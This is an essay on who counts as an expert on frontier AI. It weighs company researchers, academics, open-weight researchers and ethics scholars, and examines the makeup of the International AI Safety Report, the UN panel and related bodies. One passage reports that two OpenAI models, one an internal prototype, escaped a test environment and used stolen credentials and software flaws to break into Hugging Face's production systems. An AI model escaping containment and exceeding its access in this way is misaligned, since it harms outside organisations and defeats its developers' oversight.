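# Competing claims to AI expertise: company researchers, academics, open-weight researchers and ethics scholars

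## Who counts as an expert on advanced AI?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, journalists and much of the public treat the scientists and engineers at these companies, called company researchers here, as authorities on AI. Three other groups dispute how far that authority should extend: academics, researchers who study models with published weights, and scholars of ethics and society. Most people who must act on expert advice about AI cannot check it themselves, so what they do depends a good deal on which experts they believe.

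### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short joint text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning work in which AI systems help design and train their successors.

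The request concerns tools for a slowdown that may become necessary later. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), went further than the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

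The statement asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. By the next day OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies.

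The 2026 statement contains no data and cites no study, so it carries weight because of its signatories' affiliations. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 2023, which was equally brief, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and listed its signatories as "AI experts and public figures". The 2026 signatories identified themselves only as employees of frontier AI companies.

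That description covers many kinds of work. akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list on the first day under the title *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. In all, 267 withheld their names. Most of those who gave a job title were researchers or engineers, but the list also includes a recruiter, a labour economist, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduced a rough tally based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The share among the best-known scientists was much higher, and theirs were the names the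 press repeated.

Lawmakers took up the phrase within weeks. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on all the companies to agree at once on a common framework for pacing their work. Later that month, major developers backed an essay in which Amodei urged companies to slow down, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

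### Influence inside the companies

Company researchers have also gained influence over their own employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published by the news site Axios on 2 October, attributed this to frontier developers' dependence on a very small pool of specialists. In 2025, competition for them pushed the pay packages of the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their employers also let them give their opinions on the AI race on social media. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

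Curi gave several examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a very late stage, an independent auditing bill in California. Anthropic researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who had stayed endorsed his concerns.

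Some of this account comes from the researchers, who may overrate their part. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that internal debate is good but that the company bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. Executives also had their own reasons to shift, since a political backlash had made some regulation look inevitable. The researchers' leverage has limits too. The day before the report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

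Even so, Curi concluded that some researchers had become nearly as influential in the debate over safety and regulation as Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the scarcity explanation is right, companies give way to these researchers because few others can do their job. The bargaining power this gives them does not affect the quality of their advice on an auditing bill.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

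The rival groups differ partly in what they can get their hands on, and a few definitions help here. A model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, during training, and the weights then determine how it behaves. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, alter it and examine its internal computations. Developers release more or less of this material:

- A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. They send in a request and receive an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.
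- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer may still keep the training data and the code secret.
- A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate versions from the course of training, so that outsiders can study how the model acquired an ability as well as what it can do now.

"Frontier" refers to capability and the other terms refer to access, so a frontier model could have open weights. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Some models never leave the company that built them, and outsiders may not know they exist.

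### The rival claims

Academics base their claim to expertise on independence. They have no model to sell, and they publish results in a form that competitors can challenge. On this view, a finding that only a system's maker can check is a company announcement rather than science until someone without a stake repeats it, however able the company's researchers are. Academics can add that governments already choose them to chair the main scientific assessments of AI, the official reports in which appointed experts summarise the evidence.

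Open-weight researchers claim a different advantage. They can take a model apart, change it, and let others repeat the experiment on an identical copy, whereas users of a closed model see only its answers and cannot tell whether the developer has changed it. An open letter of 24 July 2026, which Willison quotes, builds a political case on this, arguing that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while open weights allow a broad community to find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, so it reflects what much of the industry wants as much as what researchers have found. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, though he added that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

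Scholars of ethics and society argue that many of AI's harms are sociotechnical, meaning that they arise from a system together with the people and institutions using it. Testing the model alone will not reveal these harms. For example, a screening tool's effect on job applicants depends on how an employer uses its scores and whether rejected applicants can appeal. People who study such settings, or live in them, therefore know things about AI that they could not learn by training a model.

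These groups also compete over how to define AI. Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly*, argues that expert communities, from computer scientists to civil society groups, have fought over what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it, and that what governments now try to regulate is a result of those fights. If so, governments start choosing their experts early, when they decide what AI is. A government that sees AI mainly as a technology that might escape control will look for people who understand training and testing, while one that sees it as a tool of employers and police forces will look for other experts.

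The companies' strong reply is that the decisive facts about frontier models concern systems only they can see. An incident in July 2026 supports this. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials and software flaws to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that one of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No academic or open-weight researcher could have studied it beforehand. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, and several days passed before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source. During those days, Hugging Face knew more than OpenAI about what the prototype had done.

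### Four things an expert may know

Asking what each kind of expert is supposed to be an expert in makes much of the dispute easier to follow. "AI" covers at least four subjects, and people learn about them in different ways.

| Object of knowledge | A question of that kind | How people come to know it |
|---|---|---|
| How to build a model | Which training method will improve its programming? | Training models and seeing what works |
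| How a model behaves | Will it deceive the people testing it? | Experiments, and study of its internal computations |
| What it does in society | Do firms that adopt it hire fewer beginners? | Data and fieldwork on the people and institutions concerned |
| What ought to be done about it | How much risk is acceptable for the sake of faster medical research? | Weighing values and interests, with the facts above as inputs |

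*Pacing the Frontier* makes four kinds of claim within a few sentences. The claim that AI research may soon be automated is about how AI is built. The concern that people will lose the ability to control the resulting systems is mostly about how those systems behave. The claim about competitive pressure between companies and countries is about society, and the appeal to the US government is a recommendation. A signatory who designs training methods has first-hand knowledge relevant to the first claim, but less for each claim that follows. The reverse would be true for a labour economist who signed.

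Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, imagines a surgeon who recommends an operation that would probably relieve a patient's chronic pain but would keep the patient from seeing their grandchildren for six months. The patient may reasonably refuse without doubting the surgeon's medical judgement, because the patient knows better than the surgeon how much that time with their grandchildren matters. A person who can train a frontier model is in the surgeon's position when a government asks how fast AI should advance. They may know better than anyone what the next model will be able to do, and the government should consider that knowledge, but their training did not cover how much disruption a society should accept in return for that ability.

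Sandman (2017), who writes on risk communication, argues that technical experts often claim special credibility on values and policy but deserve none. That is a little too strong for AI, because someone who has spent years watching safety tests fail may see which policies are feasible, and any sensible recommendation has to consider feasibility. But Sandman is right about values. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed another letter, asking their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). Their technical knowledge helps them judge whether a model is reliable enough to select targets, but they are in the same position as other citizens when judging whether a state should use it for mass surveillance at home.

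### Contributory and interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans asked why anyone should give special weight to scientists' advice once research had shown how much ordinary negotiation goes into scientific agreement. They answered that expertise is real, acquired through experience, and specific to a field. They also distinguished two levels of expertise, contributory and interactional. Contributory expertise is enough to do the work of a field and add to it. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work and to analyse what they are doing, but not to do the work oneself. Sociologists who spend years among physicists typically reach only the interactional level.

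Collins and Evans take their main example from the sociologist Brian Wynne. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists advised the sheep farmers there. The farmers knew how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on those hills, and they had long experience of farming beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Although they had no relevant degrees, Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts, in some respects better ones than the scientists, who were reluctant to take any advice from them. The two bodies of knowledge should have been combined, which required only one side to learn the other's language. The farmers were in no position to become radiation scientists, so it was up to the scientists to learn the farmers' language.

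The case gives the scholars of social harm a good precedent, but only for claims based on specific experience. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise". The farmers were experts because they had specific experience that the rest of the public lacked, and being affected by the fallout would not have been enough. A warehouse worker whose shifts an AI system assigns may know a great deal about how that system works in practice without having any special knowledge of whether the next frontier model will be dangerous.

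Collins and Evans argue that scientists belong with the general public on matters outside their own specialism. They add that certainty tends to grow with distance from a dispute, because people one step away hear a simplified version of it, while those at its centre keep meeting counter-arguments. A professor of computer science who has never worked with a large model may therefore be more confident about it, in either direction, than the evidence warrants. They make a partial exception for what they call referred expertise. Managers of large physics projects, for example, often cannot do their teams' work, but they have done comparable work elsewhere and know what it involves. An academic who has trained smaller models is in much the same position with frontier models.

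Company researchers have contributory expertise in building AI systems, and many also have it in studying how those systems behave. Under Collins and Evans's scheme, they speak as members of the public about labour markets or elections unless they have also worked on those subjects. Collins and Evans give scientists two roles in any public decision, as specialists in its technical part and as citizens in its political part, and want the two roles kept separate.

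Critics had told Collins and Evans that the real experts can be identified only after a controversy is over. They replied that political decisions cannot wait that long, so somebody has to draw the line between experts and non-experts in advance. They also admit that they cannot prove where the line belongs, and that their trust in specialists on specialist questions expresses a preference for a certain kind of society. In a later summary, they describe the theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. The line is harder to draw for AI than it was for sheep farming, because the four objects of knowledge overlap and the same people talk about all of them.

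### Choosing between experts from the outside

A layperson still has to decide whom to believe when people with a plausible claim to expertise disagree. To address this problem, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes people who have many true beliefs about a field, and the skill to apply them to new questions, from people who merely have a reputation for it. Standing, as used here, means reputation. Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to tell them apart: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

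Arguments are of limited help to novices, who usually can't check the premises, but novices can sometimes observe how a debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, although a polished speaker can give the same impression. This evidence is available only when experts argue in public, and a short joint statement provides very little of it.

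Agreement looks more promising, and it is what a list of 1,324 signatures seems to provide. Goldman shows with elementary probability why numbers can mislead. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H. The strength of this as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

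P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y simply copies X, both of these probabilities equal 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Someone who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are equally likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. If each expert accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, one expert's belief counts four to one in favour of H. A second expert who reached the same view independently raises this to sixteen to one, while a hundred people who simply copy X leave it at four to one.

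People who work in the same few companies, read the same internal results and talk to one another every day do not have fully independent opinions, and outsiders cannot easily tell how dependent those opinions are. Staff of rival firms give somewhat more independent evidence than colleagues do. The same caution applies to a consensus among academics who rely on the same papers, or among ethics scholars from one school of thought.

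Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Similarly, a post at a frontier developer shows only that good judges thought the holder could do the work it requires, such as helping to build or test models.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. He also warns of biases that a whole discipline shares, for instance when researchers who compete for funding overstate their evidence to outsiders. These are harder for a novice to notice than a salary. Company researchers are an obvious target for questions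 about interests, but academics need grants, and several signatories of the open-weights letter sell the chips and computing services that open models run on.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Novices can use them without having the expert's knowledge, because some claims that laypeople can't assess today become easy to check later. For example, almost nobody can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was correct. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not.

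Watson is less hopeful about the public's ability to judge. He argues that when specialists within one field disagree about an unsettled question, outsiders should suspend judgement and certainly should not ask another group of non-experts to break the tie. He is less troubled by disagreement between specialists in different fields, because they are often making different claims. This is true of some of the conflict between company researchers and their critics. An engineer who says a model has become safer and a sociologist who says its use is doing more damage may both be right.

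Goldman concedes that novices seldom have access to an expert's track record. When they do, they also need to check what it covers. A scientist who correctly predicted each rise in the capability of models has shown skill at predicting capability, but may have been quite wrong about employment. Within some years, everyone will be able to see whether the signatories were right that AI research could soon be automated, but people will still be able to dispute whether the US government should have built the tools they asked for.

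## What does it show that academics lead the main scientific assessments of AI?

Governments usually ask an academic to lead when they want a summary of what scientists know about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Academics also led most of the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and two academics helped lead California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy. No employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has led any of these projects. How much this shows about who understands AI depends on what governments wanted in a leader and where the assessors get their evidence.

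### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after their summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. It covers the capabilities of general-purpose AI, the risks at the frontier and ways to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations.

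A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the team then sends a consolidated draft to several groups:

- The Expert Advisory Panel consists of representatives whom governments and international organisations nominated. The contributor list names 29 countries, including China, as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not among them. The panel gives technical feedback only.
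- The 24 senior advisers are well-known researchers, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu.
- Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society organisations also review the draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies.

The writers consider the comments and accept those they think are right. Bengio has final responsibility for the text. A frontier developer can therefore point out an error or object to a conclusion, but cannot block it. The same applies to governments, although the British government owns the copyright and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

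### Who the assessors work for

The table counts people by the main affiliation each body gives for them. The first column leaves out Bengio, and the last covers the UN panel.

| Main affiliation | Writers of the Report | Senior advisers to the Report | Members of the UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Public or academic research institute | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Think tank, independent evaluator, charity or other body | 13 | 4 | 2 |
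| Company | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Independent, or no employer given | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 24 | 40 |

Academics lead the Report and make up most of its advisers, but fewer than half of its writers work at universities. Including research institutes such as Inria in France brings the share to just over half. Most of the other writers come from small organisations that specialise in AI policy or safety, such as Epoch AI, Forethought and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some of these groups work closely with companies. Apollo Research, for example, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Academics who cite the Report as proof of their own standing are therefore relying partly on the standing of think tanks.

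The contributor list gives only current affiliations, so it omits some contributors' industry experience. Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Girish Sastry, listed as independent, was a policy researcher at OpenAI. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto led a team at Anthropic, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University was president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At least two of the 33 writers and two of the 24 senior advisers have worked inside a leading AI company. They know how such a company operates, but their knowledge of its models goes out of date quickly after they leave.

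### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It acted on the recommendation of an advisory body that, as Minkara (2026) describes, had spent nearly a year studying gaps in international discussion of AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued an open call for candidates that October and announced a list of 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD (2026). Digital Watch reports in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* that he chose from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

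The General Assembly approved the list later in February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (UN meeting record, 2026). The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Neither objection on record was about the competence of academics. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a leading state-owned bank.

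That expert is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank and one of seven members who work mainly for companies. According to the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, the others include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of the software company Salesforce. The remaining two, Román Orús of Multiverse Computing and Awa Bousso Dramé of CoastGIS, run or helped found smaller firms. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, counts as former company staff because he now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

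No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The company members also bring less knowledge of building frontier models than readers might expect from their employers. Barral leads research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind, and Tadesse runs a laboratory in Kenya that develops AI with governments and charities. Only Nickel's biography mentions frontier AI, and he works on its alignment and democratic governance.

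### European and Californian bodies

The European Union gave academics a role that affects companies more directly. Its 2024 AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. The EU's AI Office, which published the code in July 2025, asked outside experts to chair the working groups that drafted it. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against the most serious risks. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing those risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the Frankfurt law professor Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright.

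Model providers commented on the drafts and met the chairs in separate workshops. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code, while Meta refused. The signatures show that academics can draft rules that most frontier developers find workable. They are weaker evidence that the companies agreed with the chairs' view of the risks, because the Act binds providers whether or not they sign, and signing makes it simpler for them to show that they comply.

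The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and to warn it when a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. Its members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and they must publicly declare their interests. Under these rules, the Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft employees on the UN panel could not serve on the European one.

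California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked three people to advise him on what should replace it. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It presented disclosure as a way to avoid repeating the case of tobacco companies, which had hidden their own findings about the harm of smoking from the public.

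Here too, academics had ties to companies. Li was also running World Labs, an AI start-up she had co-founded, and Chayes had spent more than two decades at Microsoft before moving to Berkeley.

### What the appointments are evidence of

The appointments do show that governments that agree on little else trust Bengio and his colleagues to summarise the evidence fairly. The American vote against the UN panel did not reject expert committees in general. The US National Academies, which convene such committees to advise the country's decision-makers, have issued reports on AI and work, AI and biotechnology and, in 2026, AI and cybersecurity (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*).

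But the appointments are weak evidence of who understands frontier models best, because governments were not trying to find that out. No country has more than two members on the UN panel. The United States has two, although Ressa said at the launch of the panel's first report that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. Guterres also sought a balance of regions and of men and women. These are sensible aims for a body that has to be credible in every country.

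Conflicts of interest matter even more. A government could believe that company researchers know most about frontier models and still refuse to let them chair an assessment, just as a court may rely on an engineer's evidence without letting the engineer judge a case against their own employer. The absence of company researchers from the chair shows that governments worry about their interests, not that governments doubt their knowledge.

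The academics' independence is a separate matter. When it released the UN panel's Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, the UN (2026) described the members as serving in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, doubted that the panel could be that independent, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. He recalled that states had disagreed about how much governments should influence the panel, but had widely agreed on protecting it from the technology industry.

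Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised broader problems in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency posts such declarations in a searchable database. The report also put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered the harms of existing systems much more thinly. Tucker and colleagues found the reason for this emphasis unclear, and noted that it matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They stressed that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she had no obvious reason to want it to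 fail.

In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A link through a donor is weaker than a salary, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding. Still, a published declaration of interests would have let readers judge the link for themselves.

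The assessments also share many of their people. Bengio has had a leading role in three of them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write the 2026 Report, was a lead writer of the California report and was a vice-chair in drafting the European code. Schaake is a senior adviser to the Report, and Oliver is on its Expert Advisory Panel. Three members of the UN panel besides Bengio (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the Report. Five organisations that supplied writers for the Report, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, are also among its reviewers.

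Some overlap is natural, since few people have both the knowledge and the time. But Goldman's caution about non-independent opinions also applies here. If a minister finds the same conclusion in the Report, the UN panel's text and the European code, fewer independent people support it than the number of documents suggests.

### How much of the evidence comes from companies

Readers can use the Report's reference list to check how far its writers depend on industry. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside references they call industry-affiliated, meaning that a for-profit AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors were affiliated with such a company. The Report cites more than 1,450 works. Of the first 601, which cover its background chapter and its sections on malicious use, 152 (25%) have an asterisk.

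| Part of the Report | References first cited there | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background on AI and its capabilities | 281 | 92 | 33% |
| AI-generated content and crime | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation | 106 | 15 | 14% |
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 28 | 33% |
| Biological and chemical risks | 74 | 13 | 18% |

The boundaries between sections are approximate because the list has no section breaks, but the contrast between cyberattacks and AI-generated content is too large for that to matter. The contrast arises because different people can observe each problem. People who lose money to a cloned voice, or find fake sexual images of themselves online, can tell the police or a researcher, or report it in a survey. The Report's sources on these harms include the FBI, legal scholars and interviews with teachers.

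When an attacker uses a chatbot to write malicious code, the clearest traces are in the records of the company that runs the chatbot. Of the 28 references on cyberattacks marked with an asterisk, 11 are documents that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google published under their own names, including several accounts of how they found and stopped such users. Others come from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which see attacks on their customers. These firms are also commercial, but they do not train frontier models, so the asterisk does not always mean that a frontier developer is assessing itself.

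The asterisks are also inconsistent. The preprint describing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has one, but the version in the journal *Nature* does not. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, has none either, although most of its authors worked at Google. A survey about deepfakes by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute has one, even though the institute is a British public research body. Since the omissions include several well-known company papers, the true share is probably somewhat above a quarter.

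A count of references does not show how much weight each one bears. Bengio and colleagues open the Report with seven developments since the previous edition, and at least three of these rest directly on what companies have disclosed:

- Several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and groups associated with states are using AI in cyberattacks.
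- Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models.

Tucker and colleagues found the same dependence in the UN panel's report. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about capabilities relied heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues think a panel that identifies this weakness should explain how it corrects for the problem.

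Companies hold information that assessors lack. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies have begun to release data on how people use their models, though gaps remain, and that signatories of the European code have promised to report serious incidents to the AI Office. For most risks, systematic data on how often harm occurs and how severe it is are still scarce. They also describe problems that even full disclosure would not solve. Developers themselves often find it hard to predict which abilities a new model will acquire or to explain why it behaves as it does, and results on standard tests do not reliably predict what it will do in real use.

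Goldman's ratio can show how much an academic panel's endorsement adds to a company's claim. Suppose the claim alone gives odds of four to one in favour of a conclusion. If the panel would accept 90% of such claims when they are true and 45% when they are false, its endorsement doubles the odds to eight to one. If it would accept 90% either way, because it cannot tell true claims from false ones, the odds stay at four to one.

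The panel's contribution therefore depends on whether anyone outside the company can check the company's claims. Claims about a released model's abilities are fairly easy to test, and the Report cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do. A company's account of who misused its service is much harder to verify because the company holds the logs, though intelligence agencies and victims may know some of what happened.

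### Weighing evidence as a skill of its own

Defenders of the academic assessors can reply that building models and judging evidence about them are different kinds of work. The Report covers virology, hacking, persuasion, employment and the design of safety tests, and no one who trains models is an expert in all of these. Its writers have to find relevant studies, spot weak ones, compare results that disagree and say how confident a reader should be. People can learn to do this well without having trained a frontier model. In Collins and Evans's terms, interactional expertise in model-building is enough.

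Two experiments in the Report's reference list show what the work involves. *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* (2024), by Paradis and colleagues at Google, describes a randomised trial in which the company's engineers finished a programming task about 21% faster with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker and colleagues at METR, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

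Both studies used random assignment, so neither result is easy to dismiss. But METR's programmers were working on large projects they already knew well, while the Google engineers all did the same set task. Weighing the two results means asking which setting is closer to the work in question, how wide the margins of error are and whether newer tools have made both findings out of date. For most of these questions, a background in experimental social science is more useful than knowing how to train a language model.

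This is a strong argument that company researchers are not automatically the best people to lead an assessment, but a weaker argument that they could not lead one. Many of them trained at universities and publish research, and some could no doubt weigh evidence as well as the people on these panels. Their employment is the main reason they are disqualified from the chair. Academics also vary in this skill, since a distinguished career in designing algorithms does not by itself teach anyone to judge a labour market study. The Report and the UN panel deal with this by combining specialists, so the ability to weigh the whole body of evidence belongs more to the team than to any one professor.

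Combining specialists has drawbacks. According to the UN transcript of the Preliminary Report's launch, Ressa said that the 40 members had written it together in about a month and a half. She said that a group this varied builds toward the centre, since the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and she called the result "the minimum we all agree on". A government can rely on such a text as a lower limit for concern, but it is less useful for finding out where the specialists disagree. Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for smoothing over differences that its mandate requires it to record.

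Assessments also go out of date quickly. The figures in the Preliminary Report ran only to May. Ressa cited the rise in top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Experts designed the test's 2,500 questions to be too hard for AI. If scores keep rising at a similar rate, a minister who relies on a figure several months old will underestimate the best models. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the UN panel is already much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports take six or seven years, but that the climate panel's slower schedule allows a far more extensive review of drafts.

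Even excellent reviewers cannot assess evidence that nobody has published. If a company runs ten safety tests and releases the results of seven, they can assess only those seven. The EU has tried to deal with this in law. Its scientific panel excludes people who work for AI providers, but when the panel lacks information it needs, it can ask the European Commission to demand it from the company.

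## How much of AI science can universities still do?

People who write scientific assessments can only weigh existing research, and a growing part of AI research needs computers that universities do not have. Universities still publish most of the world's AI papers, but they build almost none of the leading models. How much they can find out about AI therefore depends on how much of it scientists can study without training a model at the largest scale.

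### Models and computing power

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Companies and universities built five together, other bodies built two, and a university built one alone. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that universities produced no notable models in 2024.

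The research organisation Epoch AI decides which models are notable, and Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) lists its criteria. A model qualifies if it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations, had historical significance, had over a million monthly users or cost over $1 million to train. The last two favour companies, since few universities have a product with a million users or a million dollars to spend on one model. Epoch AI also counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia, so a company model with a few academic co-authors counts as industry. The figure of 87 out of 95 therefore shows fairly well who can build large models, but less well where the ideas in them came from.

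The gap in computing power between companies and universities opened quickly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on 500 of the world's largest AI systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In 2019 the most powerful was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to the AI company xAI and had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from 40% to 80% over those years, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Companies' true share may be higher, since Google publishes little about the systems that run on its own chips.

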